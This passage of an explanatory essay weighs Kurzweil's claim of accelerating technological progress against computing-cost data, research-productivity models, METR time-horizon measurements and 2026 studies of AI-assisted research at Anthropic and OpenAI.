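| 1950–1966 | The same | 2 years | Kurzweil |
| About 2001 | The same | 1 year | Kurzweil |
| 2005–2023 | Calculations on the best-value machine | About 1.3 years | Kurzweil |
| 2006–2021 | Calculations on graphics processors | 2.1 years for those common in AI research, 3.0 years for the fastest | Epoch AI |
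| Mid-2000s to 2025 | Calculations on NVIDIA data-centre processors | 2.0 years at 16-bit precision, 2.5 years at 32-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 2023–2025 | Performance of all AI chips sold | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

All the recent figures are longer than one year, whereas Kurzweil's formula implies about 0.9 years by 2023. The rows don't form a single series, since they cover different machines and different kinds of calculation. The last row is also uncertain, with Epoch AI giving a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Growth within those three years was very uneven. The computing power a dollar bought rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers moved to a new generation of chips. A forecaster with only half of the data would have seen either stagnation or a boom, depending on which half it was.

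The choice of metric makes an even larger difference. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that, for the same processors, 16-bit calculations per dollar grew by 41% a year, while memory capacity per dollar grew by only 9%, doubling every eight years. Chip designers had devoted more of each chip to the short, imprecise numbers used in AI. The researchers consider it implausible that gains from ever-shorter numbers can continue.

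A defender of the double exponential could reply that twenty years is too short a test, because each paradigm slows down as it matures and the acceleration appears only when the next one takes over. But the next paradigm would have to restore the old pace and also make up a shortfall that had reached a factor of about twenty by 2023. Unless the defender gives a date by which this should happen, the same reply could be used to explain away any slow period.

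### Lists of paradigm shifts

Kurzweil's ten-year doubling comes from his paradigm-shift rate, not from computing. In his 2001 essay, he writes that the first stages of life took billions of years, while stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands. He estimates that a paradigm shift took a century or two by the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. He also writes that the first twenty years of the twentieth century brought more advancement than the whole of the nineteenth.

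The person who draws the curve also chooses the milestones, and recent ones are easier to tell apart. Stone tools count as one milestone, although people improved them for more than two million years, while the mobile phone and the World Wide Web count as two. Suppose a historian names five events from the last ten years, five from the ninety years before that, and five from the nine hundred before that. The average gap is then about ten times longer in each older group, so progress seems to speed up towards the present. A historian who chose events the same way in 1900 would have seen progress speed up towards 1900.

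Kurzweil answered this objection in his 2005 book by plotting fifteen lists of events drawn up by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They all showed the same acceleration. This addresses the suspicion that he picked the events to suit his theory, but not the problem that recent events look larger, because the compilers all lived at about the same time and would share that bias.

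Even people who trust the lists can disagree about what they show. In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected many of the lists, fitted the milestones with both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which eventually flattens. He preferred the logistic and concluded that the rate of change had peaked and would decline. Kurzweil disagreed with him, though both used largely the same dates.

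Kurzweil's figures for the past do not quite fit his ten-year doubling either. He says the twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000, but a steady ten-year doubling would give only about 14. To get 25, the rate would have to double about every 18 years, and the laureate's hundred years of progress would then take about 41 calendar years. Kurzweil could answer that the doubling time used to be longer, since he believes the acceleration is itself increasing. But his argument would then depend even more on the lists, which would have to show that the doubling time has shortened.

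Steady exponential trends are common outside computing. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees with popular writers on that point. It also quotes some of their broader claims, including one book's statement that technical progress in general is "improving exponentially", with batteries as an exception. If a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year, the trend is exponential but does not accelerate in percentage terms, so even many such trends would not establish Kurzweil's premise.

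Income is a broader measure of progress than any single technology. Kurzweil told Science Friday that US income per person is ten times what it was a century ago, which works out to a doubling about every thirty years. If growth was steady and the rate of progress is the dollars of income added each year, that rate also doubles about every thirty years, and the laureate's century shrinks to about 52 years. Income statistics leave out much of the value of new goods, such as free software and better medicines. But to bring the doubling time down to ten years, the missing share would have to grow enormously from one decade to the next.

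### Better tools and harder problems

Kurzweil also has a theoretical reason to expect acceleration, the feedback between computing power and engineers' knowledge. If V is again the computing power that a unit of money buys and N is spending on computing, his model reduces to

dV/dt = c × N × V,

where c is a constant. If N grows at a steady percentage rate g from a starting value N₀, the solution is

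V(t) = V(0) × exp[(c × N₀ / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)],

which is a double exponential.

The result depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. In the first equation, a given amount of spending raises V by the same *percentage* whether the technology is primitive or advanced. Better tools make the work easier, but the remaining problems may also be harder, because engineers tend to solve the easy ones first. Economists allow for both effects by adding an exponent φ (phi):

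dV/dt = c × N × V^φ.

When φ equals 1, this is Kurzweil's model. If φ is greater than 1, V grows like a hyperbola and reaches infinity in a finite time. If φ is less than 1, rising difficulty cancels part of the help from better tools, and growth settles at a constant percentage rate, g/(1 − φ). The percentage rate then doesn't keep rising, even though the feedback Kurzweil describes is real and spending keeps growing exponentially. If spending stops growing, the rate gradually falls towards zero.

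*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates the research effort behind Moore's law by dividing companies' spending on chip research by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35% a year, but sustaining that rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

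Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If keeping the percentage growth rate the same over that period took 18 times the effort, φ is roughly 0.8. So a small departure from Kurzweil's assumption is enough to turn a double exponential into an ordinary one.

This finding supports both the view that progress is constant and the view that it is slowing. The number of transistors per chip grew at a constant percentage rate for more than four decades, but that growth rate divided by the number of researchers fell to about an eighteenth of its original level. Someone who counted the transistors added each year could even use the same history to say that progress was accelerating, without making an arithmetic mistake.

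Which measure is useful for a forecast depends on what happens to the research workforce. If the workforce keeps growing by almost 7% a year, as it did in the chip industry, a forecaster can extend the output trend. If it stops growing and φ stays near 0.8, the percentage growth rate will halve each time the technology improves 32-fold. Bloom and his co-authors found falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole, where it halved about every 13 years.

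Their explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find, but eighteen times as many researchers could instead be producing less per person because competing companies duplicate each other's work. In that case, hiring more people would bring smaller and smaller gains even if the technology itself were not getting harder to improve.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves had made a related argument against Kurzweil in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They wrote that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further, an effect they called the "complexity brake." Cheaper hardware doesn't remove this need. They thought human-level AI would require a scientific understanding of human thought, and that this understanding was not growing exponentially.

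Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be as complicated as they supposed, because its design has to fit into the genome. In *celebrating*, a collection of his essays, Kurzweil (2020) puts the genome at 23 million bytes after compression and argues that the brain gets its detail by repeating simple patterns and by learning. This is a good answer to the claim that every part of the brain has its own separate design, but a weaker answer to the brake, because a short set of instructions can take a long time to understand. Biologists have had the complete sequences of many small genomes for decades and still don't know what some of the genes do.

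AI has since advanced mostly by a route that neither side emphasized. Developers trained large networks on huge amounts of text, without a scientific theory of thought or the detailed brain scans that Kurzweil expected to copy. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but it did not hold back AI as Allen and Greaves expected, because advances in AI did not depend on first making those advances in neuroscience.

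Kurzweil accepts that unaided human researchers eventually couldn't keep up the pace. His 2001 essay relies on machine intelligence to take over, with artificial scientists who think thousands of times faster than people. N in the equation could then keep growing after the supply of human researchers ran out. But the later acceleration would then depend on machine intelligence, whose arrival date is itself in dispute, so a forecaster can't use that acceleration to predict the date.

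### Why the bend is hard to see

Critics of trend extrapolation often point out that no exponential can continue forever. Kurzweil agrees that each single technology eventually levels off. The usual model is a *logistic curve*, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, which starts out almost exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. If y is the metric, L the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, then

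dy/dt = r × y × (1 − y/L).

The last bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused, and the percentage growth rate is r times that share. A metric at 1% of its ceiling therefore still grows at 99% of its initial percentage rate. The bracket also equals the ratio of the metric to the value it would have reached if exponential growth had continued without limit.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate, as a share of the initial rate | Value, as a share of the unlimited exponential | Growth left before the ceiling | Time since 1%, in initial doubling times |
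|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99% | 100-fold | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 10-fold | 3.5 |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 4-fold | 5.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 1.1-fold | 9.8 |

When a logistic curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential that matches its early growth. Normal yearly variation can produce a gap that large. Farmer and Lafond's figures give a typical yearly shock of about 24% for transistor prices, so nobody could tell from the prices whether the ceiling was ten times the current level or a thousand times.

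The slowdown is not much clearer at the halfway point. If transistors per dollar followed a logistic curve with the same initial growth and noise, they would take about nine years to go from 1% to 50% of the ceiling, where they would be at half the exponential trend's value. But random shocks alone typically move the price by about a factor of two in nine years. By the time the slowdown can be distinguished from the noise, less than one doubling may remain.

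Noise can also make a trend that is still exponential look as if it is approaching a ceiling. After a few slow years, a fitted logistic curve may level off just above the latest measurement. Early in a trend, the estimate of the ceiling, L, depends mostly on a few recent points, so one new measurement can change it several-fold.

Kurzweil also replies that when one S-curve flattens, another method starts a new one, and the series adds up to continued exponential growth. In his anniversary collection, he adds that the successor is usually already at work in some small market. When engineers reached the limit of shrinking vacuum tubes around 1960, transistors were already well established in portable radios. Forecasters can therefore look for successors in small markets as well as studying the curve, though a method that does well in a small market may never succeed in a larger one.

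A series of S-curves can also stop. Aircraft speed records rose through propellers and several kinds of jet engine, each with its own S-curve, but the record has stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976. Faster aircraft were physically possible, but no government or company wanted one enough to pay for it. New methods have often replaced old ones, but we can't tell from the number of past replacements whether another will follow.

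### How long will a trend last?

A forecaster can know that a trend must flatten eventually without knowing when. The American blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, argues that people who use this point to dismiss AI forecasts usually don't address timing. He collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to flatten earlier than it did. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. His other examples are the official solar scenarios and a sigmoid that researchers fitted to AI capabilities early in 2026, shortly before a new model exceeded it. He chose these examples to support his argument, but he also includes the aircraft records, which did flatten.

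Alexander thinks the best approach is to understand what drives a trend. An epidemiologist can estimate when an epidemic will slow from how fast the disease spreads and how many people remain to be infected. If a forecaster knows nothing about the cause, he recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule that a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The reasoning is simple. Someone who comes across a process at a random moment is equally likely to arrive in the first half of its life or the second. If it has already lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

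t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is one half. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it is seven years old and the rule gives it an even chance of lasting at least seven more. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used the same reasoning about the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he visited it in 1969. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

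The rule is less favourable to long extrapolations than Alexander's title suggests. Under it, a seven-year-old trend has only a 22% chance of lasting another 25 years. In 2001, Kurzweil's computing trend, which he now dates from 1939, would have had a 71% chance of lasting the 25 years he needed for his reply to the laureate.

But the answer depends on when the trend began, and people can reasonably choose different dates. Alexander notes that AI had been improving dramatically since at least 2017. Using that date would lower the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 18%. Someone who dates the trend from the "reasoning" models of late 2024 would put the chance at about 50%, while someone who sees AI as a continuation of Kurzweil's computing trend would put it at 2%.

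The observer may also not arrive at a random moment. Few people argue about a trend until it has become impressive, and by then it may be closer to its end than the rule predicts. Other knowledge can also make the rule useless, as the physicist Carlton Caves showed in 2000 with a bet about dogs. By Gott's reasoning, a dog over ten years old has an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet against this for several old dogs, and Gott declined. Alexander recommends the rule only when forecasters are truly ignorant, but he also says they know a fair amount about AI, such as what data centres cost, which implies that they should use that knowledge instead.

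The rule also gives different answers depending on how a trend's age is measured, and it provides no basis for choosing one measure over another. Moore's law is about sixty years old, so in calendar time it has an even chance of lasting another sixty. Its age could equally be measured by the number of transistors ever made. If that total doubles every two years, the rule gives the trend an even chance of ending within two years.

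Sixty more years of Moore's law would mean thirty more doublings of the number of transistors on a chip. On a flat chip, transistors would have to sit about 33,000 times closer together, which would make the spacing much smaller than an atom. Stacking them in layers could provide some of the growth, but an engineer who knows the size of an atom can already make a better forecast than one based on extending the trend.

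## What AI capability trends show

Kurzweil expected progress to speed up once machines could help design their successors. AI companies now use their own systems this way, so researchers can test his fourth premise in real time. The metric they cite most often comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI systems can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

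Most AI tests report a percentage of correct answers, which can't rise above 100 even if the systems keep improving. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a metric with no ceiling, called the *time horizon*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

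METR first times people on a set of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the current set of 228 tasks, which are mostly software work and range from looking up a fact to training a program that sorts data into categories. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the tasks, this didn't produce a usable time, so METR uses an expert's estimate.

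Each AI then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. How long the AI takes doesn't matter. METR fits a curve to each AI's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds, t is the number of minutes the task takes a human, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The left side equals zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

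Suppose α is 3.6 and β is 0.6. The horizon is then 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The same AI would succeed at 35% of tasks that take a person 128 minutes, and would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 13 minutes. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can be trusted with an hour's work, nor does it show whether the AI's success carries over to real jobs.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons to grow exponentially. Kwa and colleagues' line nevertheless accounts for 98% of the variation in their data. However, because the horizons rise from seconds to hours, a line can fit very well even if it misses a change of pace.

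### The starting date decides the answer

METR's doubling times depend on which models it includes. The 2023 and 2024 rows below come from its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last two columns are independent calculations based on the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for a 100-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | 3.8 years |
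| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 2.4 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.6 years |
| Later readings in 2026 | About 4 months | 8-fold | 2.2 years |

A line fitted to all the data since 2019 shows steady doubling, and a line fitted only to the data since 2024 shows steady doubling at more than twice the speed. Each line alone shows ordinary exponential growth, and only comparing the two reveals the acceleration.

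A late starting date gives a more current estimate but leaves fewer models to base it on. In the January table, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) 60 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 320 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, every 89 days from there to GPT-5, and every 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. In November 2025 a forecaster could have concluded that the fast growth had ended. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 was released with a horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5.

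The later estimates come from the UK AI Security Institute, which used METR's 80% horizon, and from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Their doubling times of about four months are much shorter than the long-run trend's but longer than 89 days. There is therefore fairly good evidence that doubling times shortened around 2024, but the horizons do not show that they have kept shortening. Nagy and colleagues had the same difficulty with older information technology, because a single speed-up fitted the data about as well as continuous acceleration.

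If progress sped up only once, a forecaster can extend the new trend line. But if doubling times keep shrinking, every straight line on the chart will give dates that are too late, even one fitted to the newest models.

### METR runs out of long tasks

METR can estimate an AI's time horizon well when the AI succeeds at most of the short tasks and fails at most of the long ones. Once the AI succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, the horizon, where the fitted curve crosses 50%, lies beyond the data, and a few successes or failures can move it a long way. On its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026, a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

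In June METR published three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. Longer tasks would help, but timing four attempts at a 100-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work, and METR needs many such tasks.

METR's choice of statistical method matters less than the shortage of long tasks. A correction in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At one doubling every 89 days, that is only about a month of progress. Larger errors also look smaller when converted into time. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 64 hours instead of 16, the trend would be two doublings further along, or about eight months at the four-month pace. An eight-month uncertainty hardly matters when choosing between dates 75 years apart, as on Kurzweil's panel, but it makes it impossible to tell from the horizons whether progress sped up during 2026.

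### A plateau that did not arrive

The AI sigmoid in Alexander's collection of premature plateaus came from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint by Ge, Bastani and Bastani dated February 9, 2026. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, fell on June 6, 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but the inflection point of that curve was far in the future.

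A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Kwa and colleagues give a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model released in April 2025, so by a rough calculation the fitted ceiling was between three and four hours. Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the preprint, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview passed 16 hours. METR had by then enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but the larger set is unlikely to explain horizons at least three times the fitted ceiling.

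The curve went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in minutes, while METR worked with logarithms. If a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of eight minutes when the true value is four, that adds 16 to the total squared error. Missing a recent model's 150-minute horizon by only 10% adds 225, so the shape of the curve depends almost entirely on a handful of models from 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the twofold miss counts about 50 times as much as the 10% miss.

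Ge and colleagues' curve did fit the data closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is not like-for-like, because METR was not trying to minimize errors in minutes. Both figures also measure the fit to data used to draw the curves, which is poor evidence of how well a curve will forecast, as the tests of Moore's law and Wright's law showed.

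They also offer a theory of why growth might slow. Since late 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ge and colleagues treat this as a separate technology that multiplies the abilities of the underlying language model:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning).

The base and reasoning terms each follow their own logistic curve. In the fitted model, the base term has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning term in June 2026. On this account, the exponential trend since 2019 consists of two logistic curves, the second beginning as the first levelled off, and the trend will end unless developers find a third.

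This is close to Kurzweil's picture of one paradigm taking over from another, except that he expects the next one to arrive. Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about multiplying several logistic curves together. In their simplified version, k technologies all grow exponentially at first and then level off one by one. The combined growth rate starts at about k, drops to k − 1 when the first levels off, and continues down to zero, so progress slows in steps well before the final plateau. METR's horizons instead began doubling faster around 2024. The fitted model can produce such a speed-up because reasoning adds almost nothing at first and then grows quickly, but the theorem leaves out this delayed growth.

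The scores for the two-part model are hard to interpret. Its mean squared error was 204 with logistic curves in both parts and 2,875 with exponential curves in both. The second figure is odd, because the exponential version contains a simple exponential as a special case, and METR's simple exponential had an error of 340. The scores must therefore depend partly on how each curve was fitted, and they are weak evidence of which shape is right.

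The single sigmoid failed within weeks, but the two-part theory is harder to test. METR's horizons can't show whether growth slowed after June 2026, because they had already reached the limit of the task set in May. Ge and colleagues said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. Their claim that growth depends on further breakthroughs may still be correct, but it doesn't specify when the breakthroughs will stop.

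### Is a doubling always the same size?

Ge and colleagues accepted METR's horizon estimates but disputed the curve fitted to them. In an October 2026 study of 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, instead examined how well METR had estimated the horizons.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, f, that can bend but never fall:

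log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

In Model 1, all the AIs share the same f and the same β, and only α differs between them. Model 2 adds a hidden difficulty for each task, because two tasks that take a person an hour may not be equally hard for an AI. It also allows for the possibility that related tasks are unusually hard or easy together, and that an AI's repeated attempts at one task tend to give the same result. The approach comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time.

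They compared the models by cross-validation, fitting each one to four-fifths of the data, predicting the remaining fifth, and repeating until they had predicted every fifth. Their baseline was a version of METR's formula with one value of β for all AIs. This version had already beaten METR's original on 11 of 12 measures, and Model 2 predicted success better overall than it did.

The flexible curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In METR's task set, half-hour tasks are not much harder for an AI than two-minute ones. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

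Nguyen and Fithian's result affects what the exponential growth of the horizons means, though they don't dispute the growth itself. Leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so small gains in ability would have produced large gains in horizon. After that, each doubling required a larger gain in ability, yet the doublings came faster. If the finding holds, progress in the models' underlying ability sped up even more around 2025 than METR's chart suggests.

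Nguyen and Fithian do not make this inference, and it has an obvious weakness. The flat stretch might come from the particular tasks METR wrote, and a different set might produce a flat stretch elsewhere or none at all. Nobody yet knows the shape of the curve for tasks that take people several weeks, because METR has too few of them. A forecaster who extends the line to a one-month horizon assumes that each doubling up to that point will be about as hard as the last.

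### Epoch's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index covers many more tests than METR's measure. It also uses item-response theory to combine results from different benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. It doesn't convert that score to human working time, so an extra point has no everyday meaning. But it can use tests that METR can't, and it did not run out of tests in May 2026.

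Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, going from roughly 8 points a year to about 15. Growth has stayed close to that rate since. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, an increase of about 16 points a year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four capability metrics and checked how well each curve predicted held-back data. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four metrics and attributes this to reasoning models. This test is more demanding than comparing how well curves fit past data, and the result supports METR's finding that something changed in 2024.

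The index gives the clearest example of a single speed-up followed by a steady pace. The rate of progress nearly doubled, which gives Kurzweil some support, but his theory needs it to keep doubling. If D, the time the rate takes to double, were as short in AI as some people now believe, his theory would not predict two years at a constant 14 to 16 points. If D were ten years, two years of data would be too few to show the acceleration.

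### METR's study of Anthropic

Public indexes mostly cover released models. Companies also have newer models that they use only internally, and these would be the first to speed up research. Four METR researchers studied this at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published its conclusions on November 5.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's report at length. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems building better AI systems. Anthropic showed METR its test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, records of code written and money spent on AI agents, and internal analyses. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

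METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, on which its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

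METR summed up the year as "roughly two years of historical progress". This estimate uses Kurzweil's unit, years of progress, for one company and is based on measurements, but it still doesn't give D. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and now stays constant, ten years of progress at the historical rate will take five calendar years. If the pace keeps doubling every year, the same progress will take just over two. Even with no further acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies anywhere from about three to eight years.

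AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate than the acceleration itself. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put it at about 80%, again with wide uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its historical rate without AI. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few fully independent contributions.

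METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might stop the acceleration within a year. It found no evidence of significant ones, but it had changed its mind about them several times during the study and was not confident in this conclusion.

### What Anthropic kept back

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on missing material. Outsiders can check the reasoning about the index but not much else.

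Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster.

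This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of data. Mother Jones reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. During the project, one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, but they give it free use of their models.

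METR had also criticized Anthropic earlier. Its May review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and objected in particular to its use of a small staff survey. METR later reviewed the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By Mowshowitz's account, the METR team behind the November study had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the result.

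Anthropic's position in September was that its pace had not doubled on a sustained basis. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for another model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

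All three estimates fall within METR's confidence interval, so the disagreement over whether Anthropic's pace has doubled is smaller than it sounds, and it depends heavily on a few of the newest data points. Mowshowitz concedes that one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic's progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. A one-off jump and a lasting increase in speed look much the same until several later models are available.

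### Other reasons for a faster pace

More computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. But METR, which saw the relevant figures, is confident that the growth of training compute did not accelerate. Growing compute contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, but growth at an unchanged rate can't easily explain why the pace of progress doubled, unless the same increase in compute had begun to bring larger gains.

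A slow starting point is a more plausible explanation. One reason METR gives for why it may have overestimated the acceleration is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that starts behind its rivals can also speed up by adopting methods they have already worked out, without the whole field speeding up. This might explain how Anthropic's pace could double while the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at its usual rate. By early 2026, however, Claude models had some of the longest time horizons in METR's series, so catching up explains less of what came later.

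The indexes also contain different tests. Benjamin Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, in which an AI works through many steps on its own, while advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because coding matters more for speeding up AI research. But those tasks could also make the index exaggerate general progress, because developers can train an AI intensively on tasks that a program can mark automatically. METR warns that its own estimate may be too high for this reason.

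The timing weakens the evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic announced in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that the share was practically zero in February. But the faster pace dates from October 2025, several months before Claude led any noticeable share of the work. Claude could have helped with smaller tasks earlier, but METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. METR's 80% estimate is for October 2026, not for the whole year.

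Individual researchers seem to be getting more done. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) estimated what this might mean for a researcher's total output. One standard economic model multiplies code by other work, with each raised to the power of its share of the researcher's time. If coding took half the time before AI, eight times as much code multiplies total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Every model METR tried gave a figure above 2, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of it. That assumption may be too generous, because AI often writes longer code than a person would.

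A company whose researchers each produce twice as much doesn't necessarily progress twice as fast, because training runs still take weeks, experiments compete for the same chips, and several people may try the same idea. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model claimed to be, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If those gains were real and the company's pace only doubled, most of the increase in individual productivity didn't speed up the company. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, consistent with its complaints in May about surveys.

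The doubling probably reflects faster progress at Anthropic on the kind of task the index measures, and AI assistance probably explains a good part of it. METR expected diminishing returns (φ below 1, in the terms of the last section) to make such an acceleration difficult. A faster year doesn't refute diminishing returns. If effective research work grows quickly enough, because of AI or for any other reason, the pace can increase for a while even though ideas are getting harder to find.

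### OpenAI's different answer

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The company warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

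The agents' success varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. In October the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September.

On a metric similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, Mother Jones reports. If heavy use of agents were enough to double the pace of progress, OpenAI should have seen something like Anthropic's result. The two companies may differ in how well they use their agents, or OpenAI's gains may come later. The particular models in Anthropic's index may also make its acceleration look larger than it is. OpenAI's report contains more data than the published version of METR's, so OpenAI's more modest result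 is easier to check for now.

Researchers credited most of the ideas in OpenAI's recent models to people. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers attributed every central idea to a human. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Researchers working on later training stages and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

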